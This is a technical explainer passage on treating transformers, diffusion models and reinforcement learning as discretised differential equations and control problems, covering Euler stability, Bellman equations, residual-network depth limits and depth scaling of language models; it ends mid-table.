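# Reinforcement learning, diffusion models and transformers as discretised differential equations and control problems

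## Differential equations, control problems and the three kinds of model

Most of the well-known AI systems of the 2020s use transformers, diffusion models or reinforcement learning. A transformer is the type of neural network inside nearly every large language model. A diffusion model makes images, video or molecular structures by starting from random noise and cleaning it up. Reinforcement learning is a way of training an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, through the rewards its actions bring. The first is an architecture, the second a way of generating data and the third a way of learning, and a single system can combine them. Developers routinely use reinforcement learning to train transformer language models, and many diffusion models have a transformer as their network.

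Reinforcement learning, diffusion models and transformers all work in steps. Differential equations describe things that change continuously, and control theory, a younger field, studies how to steer them. A computer can solve most differential equations only by dividing time into small steps, which raises the question of whether a stepwise AI system is, in effect, a differential equation already divided in this way. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the idea, proposes differential equations as a foundation for the theory of deep networks in general. The appeal is partly practical, because mathematicians have spent more than a century working out when such equations are stable and how large the errors of a stepwise solution can get. Anyone who can show that a neural network is a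 differential equation solved in steps can apply those results to it.

### States, rates of change and Euler steps

The state of a system is the quantity that changes over time, such as the temperature of a cup of coffee, the position and speed of a planet or, in a neural network, a long list of numbers. An ordinary differential equation (ODE), dx/dt = f(x, t), gives the rate of change of the state x from its current value and the time t. If f is reasonably smooth, exactly one path from each starting value satisfies the equation.

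The equation dx/dt = −x is about the simplest interesting differential equation. If x is how much hotter a cup of coffee is than the room, the coffee cools quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Starting from x = 1 at time 0, the exact solution is x(t) = e^(−t), which is about 0.368 at time 1 and 0.0067 at time 5.

Few differential equations have such a simple solution, so in practice a computer advances the state in steps. The simplest method is the Euler step, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step: new state = old state + step size × rate of change. For the coffee, with step size h, this gives new x = x − h·x = (1 − h)·x, so each step multiplies x by 1 − h.

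| Step size h | Multiplier per step | Euler result, starting from x = 1 | Exact value at the same time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.349 after ten steps (time 1) | 0.368 | accurate to about 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 after one step (time 1), and 0 ever after | 0.368 | stable but inaccurate |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.375, then 5.06 (time 10) | 0.000045 | unstable |

The discretisation error is the gap between the exact solution and the stepwise one. At time 1 it is 0.019 with steps of 0.1 and 0.0018 with steps of 0.01, so taking ten times as many steps cuts the error to about a tenth. At h = 2.5 each step overshoots zero and lands further from it than it started, so the error grows with every step.

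The limit of h = 2 for the coffee follows from a general stability test. *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (Haber and Ruthotto, 2017) states that, in networks whose layers are Euler steps, propagation is stable if |1 + hλ| ≤ 1 for every eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian, the matrix that records how the rate of change responds to the state. For dx/dt = −x the only eigenvalue is −1, which gives h ≤ 2. The paper's examples are three small networks, each with ten identical layers and step size 0.1, whose weight matrices have eigenvalues 2, −2 and ±i respectively. For small inputs, the corresponding multipliers are 1.2, 0.8 and about 1.005 per layer, so the first network amplifies small differences between inputs, the second shrinks them and the third nearly preserves them. The paper connects this behaviour to a familiar problem in deep networks, where the gradients used for training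 explode or vanish.

A stochastic differential equation (SDE) is an ODE with random noise added at every instant, written dx = f(x, t) dt + σ dW. σ sets the strength of the noise, and W is Brownian motion, the path of a particle under continual random kicks. The matching Euler step is new x = x + h·f(x, t) + σ·√h·(a random draw from a standard bell curve). The noise is scaled by √h because the variances of independent kicks add up. If one second is divided into a hundred steps, each kick must have a hundredth of the variance of a single one-second kick, and therefore a tenth of its size.

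With noise in the system, two runs from the same start end in different places, so a solver usually has to get the distribution of end points right. Coarse steps distort this distribution too. The noisy coffee, dx = −x dt + dW, settles into a bell curve with variance 0.5. With Euler steps of size h, the variance settles at 1/(2 − h), which is 0.526 for h = 0.1 and 1, double the true value, for h = 1. For h = 2.5, the variance grows without limit.

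### Control problems and the Bellman equation

A control problem adds a control u, which can be chosen at each moment to steer the state, so the rule of motion becomes dx/dt = f(x, u, t). The total cost is the sum of a running cost, which builds up along the way, and a final cost, which depends on where the state ends. When someone parks a car, the state is the car's position and speed, the control is the pedals and steering wheel, the running cost is fuel, and the final cost is the distance from the parking space. The task is to find the control that minimises the total cost, or its average if there is noise.

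In *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, E (2017) matches these parts to the training of a neural network. The state is the data as it passes through the network, and the control is the weights. The prediction error at the output is a final cost, and a penalty on large weights is a running cost. E calls this a control problem "of an unusual type" because a single choice of weights has to work for many starting points, whereas the driver has only one car to park.

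The American mathematician Richard Bellman published a general way of solving such problems in 1952. It rests on the value function V, the lowest total cost (or highest total reward) obtainable from a given state and time. For a problem with N steps, the discrete Bellman equation is

V_k(x) = minimum over u of [ cost of the step(x, u) + V_{k+1}(next state) ], with V_N(x) = final cost(x).

The lowest total cost from a state is found by choosing the step that minimises the sum of its own cost and the lowest total cost from the state it leads to. The equation is solved backwards from the end. Suppose the state moves by exactly the control, new x = x + u, for two steps, each costing u², and the final cost is x². With one step left, the best move is halfway to zero, u = −x/2, for a total of x²/2. With two steps left, minimising u² + (x + u)²/2 gives u = −x/3 and a total of x²/3. From x = 3, the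 best plan therefore goes 3, 2, 1 and costs 1 + 1 for the two steps plus a final cost of 1, for a total of 3.

This method avoids searching through whole plans, of which there are 10²⁰ when each of twenty steps has ten options. However, it requires V for every state the system might reach, and no table could hold all those values when a state has thousands of coordinates. Much of reinforcement learning consists of approximating V, or a closely related function, with a neural network.

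Reinforcement learning usually maximises reward and often has no fixed end, so its version of the Bellman equation is V(x) = maximum over a of [ r(x, a) + γ·E V(x′) ], where a is the action, r the reward, x′ the next state and E the average over randomness in the environment. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. As the time between actions shrinks to zero, the Bellman equation becomes a differential equation for V, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation.

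### The three kinds of model as update rules

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. A transformer then keeps one such vector per token and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block reads all the vectors and adds an update to every one of them:

new x = x + f_ℓ(x), for block number ℓ.

In the update f_ℓ, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. The running total is the residual stream, a picture introduced by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The block's rule is an Euler step with h = 1. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, interprets it this way, treating the tokens as particles, their vectors as positions, and attention as the force between them. Each block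 has its own weights, so the force law changes from step to step.

Some recent models do not fit the plain rule. Hyper-connections widen the residual stream into several parallel streams and let the network mix them between blocks. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *mHC*, found that unconstrained mixing improved performance but made training severely unstable, because a signal could no longer pass through a block unchanged. DeepSeek-AI restored stability by constraining the mixing. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes a modified version with four streams, in which the mixing step replaces each stream with a weighted average of all four. For such a model to approach an ODE as layers are added, its updates would have to become small and the mixing would have to change each stream less and less.

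A diffusion model's designers start from a process that ruins data: it shrinks an image slightly and adds a little noise, over and over, until only noise remains. The sampler runs this backwards. Ruthotto, in *Continuous-Time Deep Learning for Generative AI and High-Dim PDEs*, a set of lecture slides, writes the backward process as an SDE, and one Euler step of it is

new x = x + h·β·(x/2 + s(x, t)) + √(h·β)·(random draw).

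The number β is the rate at which the ruining process adds noise at that moment. The term x/2 undoes the shrinking. The network learns s, the score, which is the direction in which noisy data become more probable. Unlike with a transformer, the user can choose the step size, running the same trained network with many small steps or a few large ones.

In reinforcement learning, an agent in state x uses its policy to pick an action a, and the environment returns a reward and a new state x′, possibly at random. The new state need not be close to x. A simulated robot arm moves only a tiny distance between control signals because the simulator solves the equations of physics in small steps, but a chess move can't be divided into smaller moves. Classical control theory also starts from a known rule of motion, whereas a reinforcement learning agent typically has to find out by trial what its actions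 do.

### What plays the part of time

Each of these rules advances something, and it is not the same something. Training and text generation add two more candidates.

| What plays the part of time | One step | State | What can act as the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | a block adds its update | the vectors of all tokens | the block's weights |
| Noise level | the sampler removes some noise | the noisy image | an added drift |
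| Environment time | the agent acts and the environment responds | the situation the agent is in | the action |
| Training step | the optimiser adjusts the weights | the weights | the learning rate, the choice of data |
| Generated token | the model appends a token to the text | the text so far | the choice of token |

The characteristic updates run along layers in transformers, noise levels in diffusion models and environment time in reinforcement learning, so the three do not share a useful time axis. All three also go through training steps, as does every network trained by gradient descent, but the state on that axis is the weights, not an image or a token's vector. A theorem about small learning rates therefore has no direct bearing on whether a network's layers form a smooth path.

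The axes are easy to mix up because they are nested. Appending one token to a text takes a full pass through all the layers, as does one denoising step in a diffusion model or one decision by an agent whose policy is a neural network. Farid treats three of the five axes (layers, training steps and generated tokens) as separate "clocks" of a language model, and notes that they advance at very different rates, with the weights fixed during generation. Farid also points out that a transformer has between 6 and about 100 layers, so concepts from dynamical systems theory about long-run behaviour have to be replaced by versions for a short, fixed number of steps. On the token clock, the text only ever grows, so the system never returns to an earlier state.

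### How the idea developed

Control theory and neural networks had common ground long before transformers. Zuazua (2025), in the survey *Machine Learning and Control*, traces the link to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics of 1948 and, more loosely, to Aristotle. Bellman's method followed in 1952. The Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and colleagues set out the other classical way to find an optimal control in a 1962 book. Their method follows a single path, without needing the value of every state, and relies on the adjoint, the sensitivity of the final cost to the state at an earlier time. The adjoint is computed backwards from the end, much as backpropagation, the standard way of computing a neural network's gradients, works backwards from the output. E credits Luis Almeida, Yann LeCun and Fernando Pineda with raising the continuous view in the late 1980s, and LeCun with exploring the connection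 to control.

The residual network of 2015 prompted the modern version. It is an image classifier whose layers add to their input, as a transformer's blocks do. Its inventors had found by experiment that networks of hundreds of layers train most easily when each layer passes its input along unchanged and only adds a correction. In March 2017, E called this "quite expected from the viewpoint of dynamical systems", since a small step along an ODE also adds a small correction to the current state. E also listed what numerical analysis might contribute, including adaptive step sizes and more refined schemes than Euler's. Within months, Haber and Ruthotto proposed new architectures designed to pass the stability test.

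*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) went further and replaced the layers with a network that learns the rate of change, leaving a standard ODE solver to decide how many steps to take. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this neural ODE misread 0.42% of the test images, against 0.41% for a residual network. It used about a third as many parameters as the residual network, and its memory use does not grow with depth. MNIST is an easy test, so these results show little more than that the idea works. The paper also reported that the backward pass needed about half as many evaluations of the network as the forward pass, but in 2026 other researchers traced that figure to a logging bug, and the corrected ratio is about 0.8.

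From there the idea spread to the other models. Adding noise to a neural ODE gives a neural SDE, and Ruthotto presents residual networks, neural ODEs and neural SDEs as one progression. For transformers, *An Optimal Control Approach To Transformer Training* (2026) treats the weights as controls, whereas earlier theory had treated the network as a system of uncontrolled interacting particles. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (October 2026) still describes the control theory of transformers as a developing literature. Ye's textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) already covers optimal control, reinforcement learning and generative models in successive chapters, and Zhao and colleagues list ten earlier surveys on differential equations and deep networks.

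### Three strengths of "X discretises Y"

Numerical methods ordinarily take steps to get close to the true solution of a differential equation. In the proposal, E writes that accuracy in approximating the equation is "not our primary concern"; the aim is a network that trains well. That approach suits someone looking for ideas for new architectures, but it doesn't help someone who wants to analyse the equation and draw conclusions about an existing network. The claim that "a transformer discretises an ODE" therefore needs very different evidence depending on which of these purposes it serves.

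In the weakest sense, it means only that the update has the same form as an Euler step. Any rule that turns x into F(x) has this form, because it can be written as x + 1·(F(x) − x), which is an Euler step of size 1 for the equation dx/dt = F(x) − x. For example, the rule "multiply by −1.5" has the form of an Euler step for the cooling coffee, with h = 2.5, but repeating it produces numbers that grow in size without limit, even though the coffee cools. A shared form can suggest a design or a calculation worth trying, but by itself it doesn't justify any conclusion about behaviour.

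A stronger meaning is that the stepwise system has a continuous limit, which means it approaches one particular differential equation as the steps become smaller and more numerous. This claim is about a family of systems, so the family has to be specified. For the coffee it is obvious (shrink h), and for a diffusion sampler it is almost as obvious, because its designers usually begin with the equation. A trained 48-layer network has no obvious family, so one must first decide what the 96-layer version would be and how much smaller each layer's update becomes. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, make the second choice explicit by dividing each update by the number of layers. They show that, even with this scaling, the gap between the network and the ODE that interpolates its layers may not shrink to zero as depth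 increases unless neighbouring layers apply similar updates.

The strongest meaning is that the limit predicts the finite system at the step size it actually has. This would let control theorists draw conclusions about real systems. With h = 0.1, the equation dx/dt = −x predicts its stepwise version to within about 5% at time 1. With h = 1, the limit still exists, but the equation predicts 0.368 at time 1 when the true output is 0. Accuracy also depends on which quantity is being predicted, since even at h = 1 the equation gives the correct long-run value of zero.

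Evidence for this last kind of claim can be an error bound with actual numbers or a measurement on a trained model, but not a proof about infinitely many steps. Farid similarly marks each parallel between language models and dynamical systems as proved, measured or conjectured. Sander and colleagues proved that training can preserve smoothness across layers, but their proof covers only networks with linear layers, similar initial weights in neighbouring layers and a small enough initial loss. For networks used in practice, the similarity of neighbouring layers has to be measured.

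## A residual network and the differential equation it may approximate

A plain residual network is the simplest case in which to ask whether a stack of layers approximates an ODE. With each update divided by the number of layers L, its rule is

x_{n+1} = x_n + (1/L)·f(x_n, θ_n), for n = 0, 1, …, L − 1.

Here x_n is the state after n layers, θ_n is the next layer's weights, and f is the update function, which has the same form in every layer. Each layer is an Euler step of size 1/L, so the L layers together cover one unit of time for any L. The candidate ODE is dx/ds = φ(x, s), where s runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, and φ(x, s) equals f(x, θ_n) at each s = n/L.

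Ordinary residual networks lack the factor 1/L, but adding it doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Sander and colleagues trained ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, with and without the factor. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, both versions reached 95.5% accuracy. On the much harder ImageNet, accuracy was 77.8% without the factor and 77.9% with it. When the blocks shared their weights, the ordinary version broke down at large depth, while the scaled one kept working.

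### How far the network is from the ODE

Sander and colleagues prove that, after any layer, the distance between the network's state and the ODE's is at most

(e^K − 1)/(2K) · C/L.

K measures how strongly the update responds to the state. If two states are a distance d apart, their updates differ by at most K·d. K matters because an early error alters every later update. The factor (e^K − 1)/(2K) is 0.86 for K = 1 and 14.7 for K = 5, so sensitive layers make the guarantee much weaker. C is the largest acceleration along the ODE's path. It appears in the bound because an Euler step holds the rate of change fixed, so the step's error comes entirely from changes in that rate during the step.

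In C = max |∂φ/∂s + (∂φ/∂x)·φ|, the first term is the change in the rate due to differences between layers, and the second is the change due to the movement of the state. The second term remains even if all layers are identical, because the update depends on the state. The cooling coffee is an example, with K = 1 and C = 1, so with ten steps the error bound is 0.086, while the true error at time 1 is 0.019.

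The term ∂φ/∂s measures how fast the layers change with depth, and it determines whether a limit exists. Neighbouring layers are 1/L apart in s, so ∂φ/∂s is roughly L times the difference between their updates. If that difference is about 1/L, C stays bounded and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/L. If the difference stays fixed as the network gets deeper, C grows in proportion to L and cancels the 1/L in the bound. No proof can remove this term in general, because for φ = a·s + b the error at the output is exactly |a|/(2L).

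A small example from the same paper shows the failure. Let f = θ², and let the weights alternate between +1 and −1 from layer to layer. Every layer then adds 1/L, so a network that starts from 0 outputs 1 at any depth. Joining the weights of neighbouring layers by straight lines gives an ODE. Between two layers, its weight moves between +1 and −1, and the average of its square is 1/3. The ODE therefore ends at 1/3, and the error is 2/3 however many layers there are.

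The size of this error depends on how one fills in the space between layers. All the updates in the example equal 1, so interpolating the updates instead of the weights gives dx/ds = 1 and the correct output. Another option is to hold each layer's weights constant until the next layer begins. For transformers in which no token attends to later ones, *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) shows that, under mild conditions, the network stays within order 1/L of the resulting ODE. But each depth then has its own ODE, and the one for 48 layers need not resemble the one for 96. The paper proves convergence to a single ODE only if the weights converge to a fixed function of depth as layers are added.

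Depth alone does not guarantee that a residual network approximates an ODE. Sander and colleagues trained two 300-layer networks, one on a function of a single number and the other on the same function with its sign reversed. The paths of different inputs through the layers were smooth and never crossed in the first network, but were jagged and did cross in the second. Paths of a one-dimensional ODE cannot cross, because only one path leads on from any given state and time. For two states to swap places within one layer, their updates must differ by more than the distance between them. In the cooling coffee example, states also swap places whenever the step size exceeds 1. The second network had learned its task by overshooting in this way, which the ODE it supposedly approximates cannot do.

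Training can also keep neighbouring layers alike. The gradient for a layer's weights depends on the state entering the layer and the adjoint coming back to it. Both change by only about 1/L from one layer to the next, so neighbours that start out similar receive similar updates. Sander and colleagues proved this for linear layers, f(x, θ) = θx with θ a matrix, trained on squared error by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. If neighbouring matrices start within order 1/L of each other and follow a smooth path in the limit of large L, they stay that close throughout training, and the network approaches an ODE at rate 1/L.

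The theorem also requires each initial matrix to have norm at most 1/4 and places a strict limit on the initial loss. For data whose covariance is the identity matrix, the network's initial map must lie within about 0.04 of the best linear map, so the network is nearly trained at the start. The proof does show that gradient descent does not inherently make a smooth stack of layers less smooth, but practical networks start neither smooth nor close to the best map.

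### How the size of the updates decides the limit

Developers normally draw each layer's initial weights independently at random, so the weights of neighbouring layers are unrelated. Suppose each of L layers adds +1 or −1 at random, multiplied by some factor. If the factor is 1/L, the positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the total tends to zero as the network gets deeper. With 100 layers, it is typically about 0.1. If the factor is 1/√L, the total keeps its typical size at any depth. The Euler step of an SDE scales its noise by √h, where h is the step size, for the same reason.

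*Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) proves the corresponding limits for networks at initialisation. Independent random weights with a factor of 1/√L lead to an SDE. Weights drawn from a random process that varies smoothly with depth, with a factor of 1/L, lead to an ODE. Unlike the noise in a diffusion sampler, the noise in this SDE comes from the weights, which are drawn once and then applied to every input.

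Training changes the weights, and the trained network need not approach either limit. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) trained networks of many depths by stochastic gradient descent and measured how the weights changed with depth. The scalings they found differed markedly from what the neural ODE literature had assumed. Depending on details such as the smoothness of the activation function (the nonlinear function inside each layer), the limit could be a different ODE, an SDE or neither. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) later derived the limiting equations for these cases. An ordinary residual network may therefore not have an ODE limit, and a designer who wants one has to build it in, mainly through the factor on the updates.

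The factor also affects what a network can learn. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, explain this with a toy network whose state h is a single number and whose layers each have two weights:

new h = h + L^(−α)·w₂·w₁·h, with α = 1 for the factor 1/L and α = 1/2 for 1/√L.

If training changes the weights by δ₁ and δ₂, the layer's update changes by L^(−α)·(w₂δ₁ + w₁δ₂ + δ₁δ₂)·h. For the whole network to change by a moderate amount, each of its L layers should contribute about 1/L, so δ₁ and δ₂ must be of size L^(α−1). With α = 1 they do not shrink with depth, and the product δ₁δ₂ is about as large as the other two terms. With α = 1/2 they shrink like 1/√L, and so does the product's share of the change, which is down by a factor of ten at 100 layers. Each layer then learns almost as if it were linear in its weights, which theorists call lazy training, although the network as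 a whole is still nonlinear.

### The ODE of the average layer

These results leave out the combination that a developer would most naturally try, which is ordinary random weights with a factor of 1/L. At the start of training, the random updates cancel and the network passes its input along almost unchanged. Chizat (2026), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, a paper first posted in 2025, works out what happens next. Each layer now has M units, which can be neurons or attention heads, and the layer adds up their outputs:

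new x = x + (1/(LM))·[φ(x, z₁) + … + φ(x, z_M)],

where z_j holds the weights of unit j. In the limit, the sum over units becomes an average:

dx/ds = E[φ(x, Z(s))],

where Z(s) is a random unit from depth s and E is the average over all such units. Chizat calls this the neural mean ODE. It is a mean-field limit, since it keeps track only of how the weights are distributed at each depth. Starting from independent random weights, after any fixed number of gradient descent steps, the network differs from the mean ODE by an error of order

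1/L + 1/√(LM)

with high probability, provided the units respond smoothly to their inputs and weights.

The term 1/L is the Euler error. The term 1/√(LM) is a sampling error, like that of an opinion poll with LM respondents. It depends on the total number of units in the network, LM, rather than the number per layer, M, because the state changes by only about 1/L per layer. Neighbouring layers therefore act on almost the same state, and their random differences average out, even with one unit per layer. Earlier theorems had an error of 1/L + 1/√M, which vanishes only if the layers become infinitely wide. For L = M = 100, ignoring constants, the second term falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

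Sander and colleagues' theorem requires each layer to resemble the next, but in Chizat's setting, neighbouring layers can be completely different as long as the average over a stretch of layers changes slowly with depth. Differences between neighbouring layers therefore do not rule out an ODE limit.

The hard part of the proof is that training makes the random weights dependent on one another, since every unit's gradient depends on all the other units. Chizat shows that this dependence stays weak, because the units affect one another only through the states passed forward and the adjoints passed backward, both of which are close to their non-random limits.

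Chizat tested the predicted rate by training networks with ten-dimensional states on ten random input–output pairs for 100 steps, by which time the loss was close to zero. A network with 1,000 layers of 1,000 units each stood in for the mean ODE. The output error closely followed 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM). For 100 layers with a single unit each, that is about 0.024, nearly all of it sampling error. Chizat fitted the two coefficients to the data, so the experiment supports the predicted dependence on L and M but doesn't predict the size of the error in advance.

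A larger experiment with 2,100 networks also varied D, the dimension of the state. For a standard block of two weight matrices and with some limits on the gradients, the theorem's error becomes 1/L + √(D/(LM)). The measurements agreed with this except when D was large compared with LM. In that case, the errors could grow sharply, as the theory also suggests, because they start to compound from layer to layer.

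The dependence on D matters in transformers, where M is usually comparable to D and the sampling term is therefore about 1/√L. At 64 layers the sampling term is 0.125, eight times the Euler term of 0.016. Constants could change this comparison a good deal. The theorem's constants also grow with the number of training steps, so it gives no usable error figure for a model trained for hundreds of thousands of steps.

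Chizat also connects the different limits by multiplying every update by an extra factor α. With α = 1, the limit is the mean ODE, and the units learn nonlinearly. If α grows with the size of the network, but more slowly than √(LM), the limit is still an ODE, but in the lazy regime. When α is about √(LM), the initial randomness no longer averages out, and the first pass through the network follows an SDE. For layers of fixed width, this choice of α gives the factor 1/√L again.

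### Tuning a shallow network and training a deep one

The most practical use of these limits so far is in choosing training settings. Before training a large model, developers have to pick a learning rate, a size for the initial random weights and several other hyperparameters, and trying many values at full scale takes too much compute. If a shallow and a deep network approximate the same limit, the best settings for one should be nearly the best for the other. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) presents the idea this way, treating models of finite size as discretisations of an infinite one. For width, developers already had μP (maximal update parameterisation), a set of rules for adjusting the settings as layers get wider. An influential earlier analysis had argued that no scaling factor on the updates would let settings transfer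 across depth in the same way, and that 1/√L was the best compromise.

Dey and colleagues tested this on transformer language models with 2 to 128 layers. They compared an ordinary parameterisation, μP, and two extensions of μP that multiply the updates by 1/√L and 1/L respectively. The 1/L version, called CompleteP, also adjusts some settings of AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models. The researchers tuned the learning rate and the size of the initial weights at 2 layers and then varied the depth, training each model on 300 million tokens. CompleteP was the only parameterisation whose best values stayed the same up to 128 layers, and the only one whose models consistently improved with depth without new tuning.

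To measure savings, Dey and colleagues trained models of 75 million to 1.9 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for spending a computing budget well. The largest models gave these results:

| Shape of the model | Factor on each update | Validation loss | Compute saved relative to μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | none (μP) | 2.302 | – |
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 1/√L | 2.326 | −19.6% |
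| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 1/L (CompleteP) | 2.286 | 11.8% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | none (μP) | 2.386 | – |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 1/√L | 2.417 | −23.7% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 1/L (CompleteP) | 2.330 | 34.4% |

A developer who is free to choose the model's shape would not build the 179-layer CompleteP model, because its loss is still higher than that of any of the 32-layer models. The relevant saving for that developer is therefore 11.8% rather than 34.4%. CompleteP does allow narrower, deeper models. A model whose width is only about 12 times its depth comes within 1% of the best loss, whereas μP needs a ratio of about 39. Such models suit hardware with little memory, which can load one layer at a time. The trend across model sizes is based on only three sizes, and the theory behind CompleteP assumes a fixed number of training tokens, although the savings appeared when that number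 grew with the model.

Later work has mostly confirmed the advantage of 1/L and linked it more closely to the toy calculation. In that calculation, the problem with 1/√L comes from the product of two weight changes, so a block with a single weight matrix should not have this problem. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) draws this distinction in its theory. In its experiments on GPT-2-style transformers, whose blocks contain several matrices, the best learning rate remained stable across depths under CompleteP-style scaling but shifted under 1/√L-style scaling. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) extended the recipe to a newer family of optimisers and tested it at depths from 3 to 192 layers.

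None of these experiments measured how far a trained model is from an ODE, and the transfer has other possible explanations. In *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness*, Wong (2026) derives the factor 1/L without taking depth to infinity. With this factor, the bounds on the loss's slope and on how fast that slope changes do not depend on depth, so a learning rate that is safe for a shallow network is safe for a deep one. In Wong's tests on GPT-2 models, one learning rate remained the best from 2 to 128 layers with the optimisers Muon and MOGA.

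Transfer can also occur without 1/L scaling. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) reports that, with its optimiser, the best learning rate stayed near 0.25 under all three residual scalings it tried. So although the ODE view predicts successful transfer, observing it is weak evidence that a particular model follows an ODE. Testing that requires direct measurements of the model's layers, which the next section covers.

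### Convergence proofs for transformers in training

Chizat's general theorem is for plain gradient descent, which developers rarely use to train transformers. It also assumes that a unit's output responds to its weights at a bounded rate. Attention breaks this assumption because it multiplies several weight matrices together, so its sensitivity grows as they grow. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (Gibson and Reisinger, 2026) addresses both problems. AdamW shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and Gibson and Reisinger show that this keeps all weights within a fixed region throughout training, where attention's sensitivity stays bounded. They note that without such a limit, the natural extension of earlier proofs would give error bounds that grow triply exponentially with the number of training steps.

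Gibson and Reisinger obtain a limit that is a system of ODEs, one per token, coupled by attention. For a transformer with L layers and H attention heads per layer, the error is of order 1/L + 1/(L^(1/3)·√H). With 64 layers and 64 heads, and constants left out, the second term is about 0.031, against 0.016 for Chizat's rate. The slower rate comes with a stronger guarantee. Chizat's bound covers the inputs in the training set, while Gibson and Reisinger bound the error for all inputs of limited size at once, including those outside the training set, and their bound does not get worse as the number of tokens grows.

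The transformer in this theorem is still simplified. It has only attention layers, without the small networks that process each token separately or the normalisation layers that rescale the state in practical models. Each token can attend to all the others, as in image models, whereas in most language models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The updates include an explicit factor of 1/(LH), and the result applies to a fixed number of training steps.

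Two other papers from 2026 start from the continuous model and study whether training it works. Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, study attention with infinitely many layers and heads, and fix one of its weight matrices for technical reasons. They prove that gradient training reaches the lowest possible loss if the initial loss is small enough and the training inputs are sufficiently distinct. Liu and Herty (2026), in *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, prove that the equations for the tokens and the weights have exactly one joint solution at every training time. Their guarantee that training finds the best weights from any starting point holds only for a single attention layer with a loss term that keeps the weights spread out. For deep transformers they also assume a good starting point, as Sander and colleagues did for linear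 networks. The existence of a limiting ODE is therefore better established than any claim about which ODE training converges to.

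## Depth in trained language models: is it a smooth path?

Researchers can record a token's state after every layer of a trained language model to check whether the updates are small and similar from one layer to the next. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* and also measured how the loss falls with depth. They concluded that most layers make small updates of similar size, but that these updates probably don't follow a smooth path.

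### Three accounts of what an extra layer adds

Liu and colleagues compare three accounts of depth. In compositional assembly, layers build up abstractions, with early layers handling syntax, for example, and later ones meaning and reasoning. If so, a deeper model would keep a shallower model's early stages and add new ones on top, and the representations of simple inputs would stop changing at an early layer. In procedural assembly, the layers are steps along a smooth path, as in a neural ODE, and extra layers make the steps finer. In ensemble averaging, many layers do much the same job with different errors, and extra layers help because the errors partly cancel.

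The main measurements come from Pythia, a family of open language models. In the 24-layer version, Liu and colleagues measured the angle between a token's state before and after each layer, for about two million tokens of web text. The first and last layers turn the state by nearly 90°, and the middle layers turn it much less. For 99.6% of tokens, the pattern resembles an even turn of 0.45 radians (26°) in every middle layer. The states of the other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly change in the middle layers.

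In deeper Pythia models, the average turn per middle layer is smaller, roughly in proportion to 1/L for L layers. This counts against compositional assembly, where extra layers would add new stages and leave the existing ones unchanged, but it fits both of the other accounts. To distinguish between those two, Liu and colleagues measured the angle between consecutive layers' updates. On a smooth path with many layers, this angle should be close to zero, but in the models it is typically large. Models from the Qwen-2.5 and OPT families gave broadly similar results.

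### How the loss falls with depth

Liu and colleagues also fitted the formula

loss = a/D^α + b/L^β + c/T^γ + e

to published results for Chinchilla, a series of language models that DeepMind trained at many sizes. D is the dimension of the state, T is the number of training tokens, and e is the loss that no model can avoid. The fit used 203 data points, after the researchers dropped the 40 with the highest loss, most of them from early in training. The depth exponent β came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the depth term. Leaving the unusual first and last layers out of the count gave 1.1 ± 0.2. The error bars are themselves uncertain: when the researchers resampled the data 200 times, the exponent averaged 1.01 and varied by only 0.02.

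They ran a teacher–student experiment to find out what exponent each account predicts. In this setup, one network (the teacher) supplies the correct outputs and another (the student) learns to reproduce them. The teacher had 128 layers and the students between 6 and 48, all without attention. The teacher's state follows a smooth path when its layers share weights, and moves more like a random walk when each layer has its own random weights.

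The predictions depend on how the errors of separate layers add up. The sum of L errors of equal size is L times as large as one error if they all point in the same direction, but only about √L times as large if they are independent. The loss is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the output raises the loss in proportion to the square of the error.

| What limits the student | Error per layer | Total of L independent errors | Predicted loss | Measured exponent |
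|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth teacher, fully trained student: Euler error | 1/L² | 1/L^(3/2) | 1/L³ | close to 3 |
| Smooth teacher, partly trained student: poorly fitted layers | 1/L | 1/√L | 1/L | close to 1 |
| Irregular teacher: each layer approximates the whole transformation | 1/L | 1/√L | 1/L | close to 1 |

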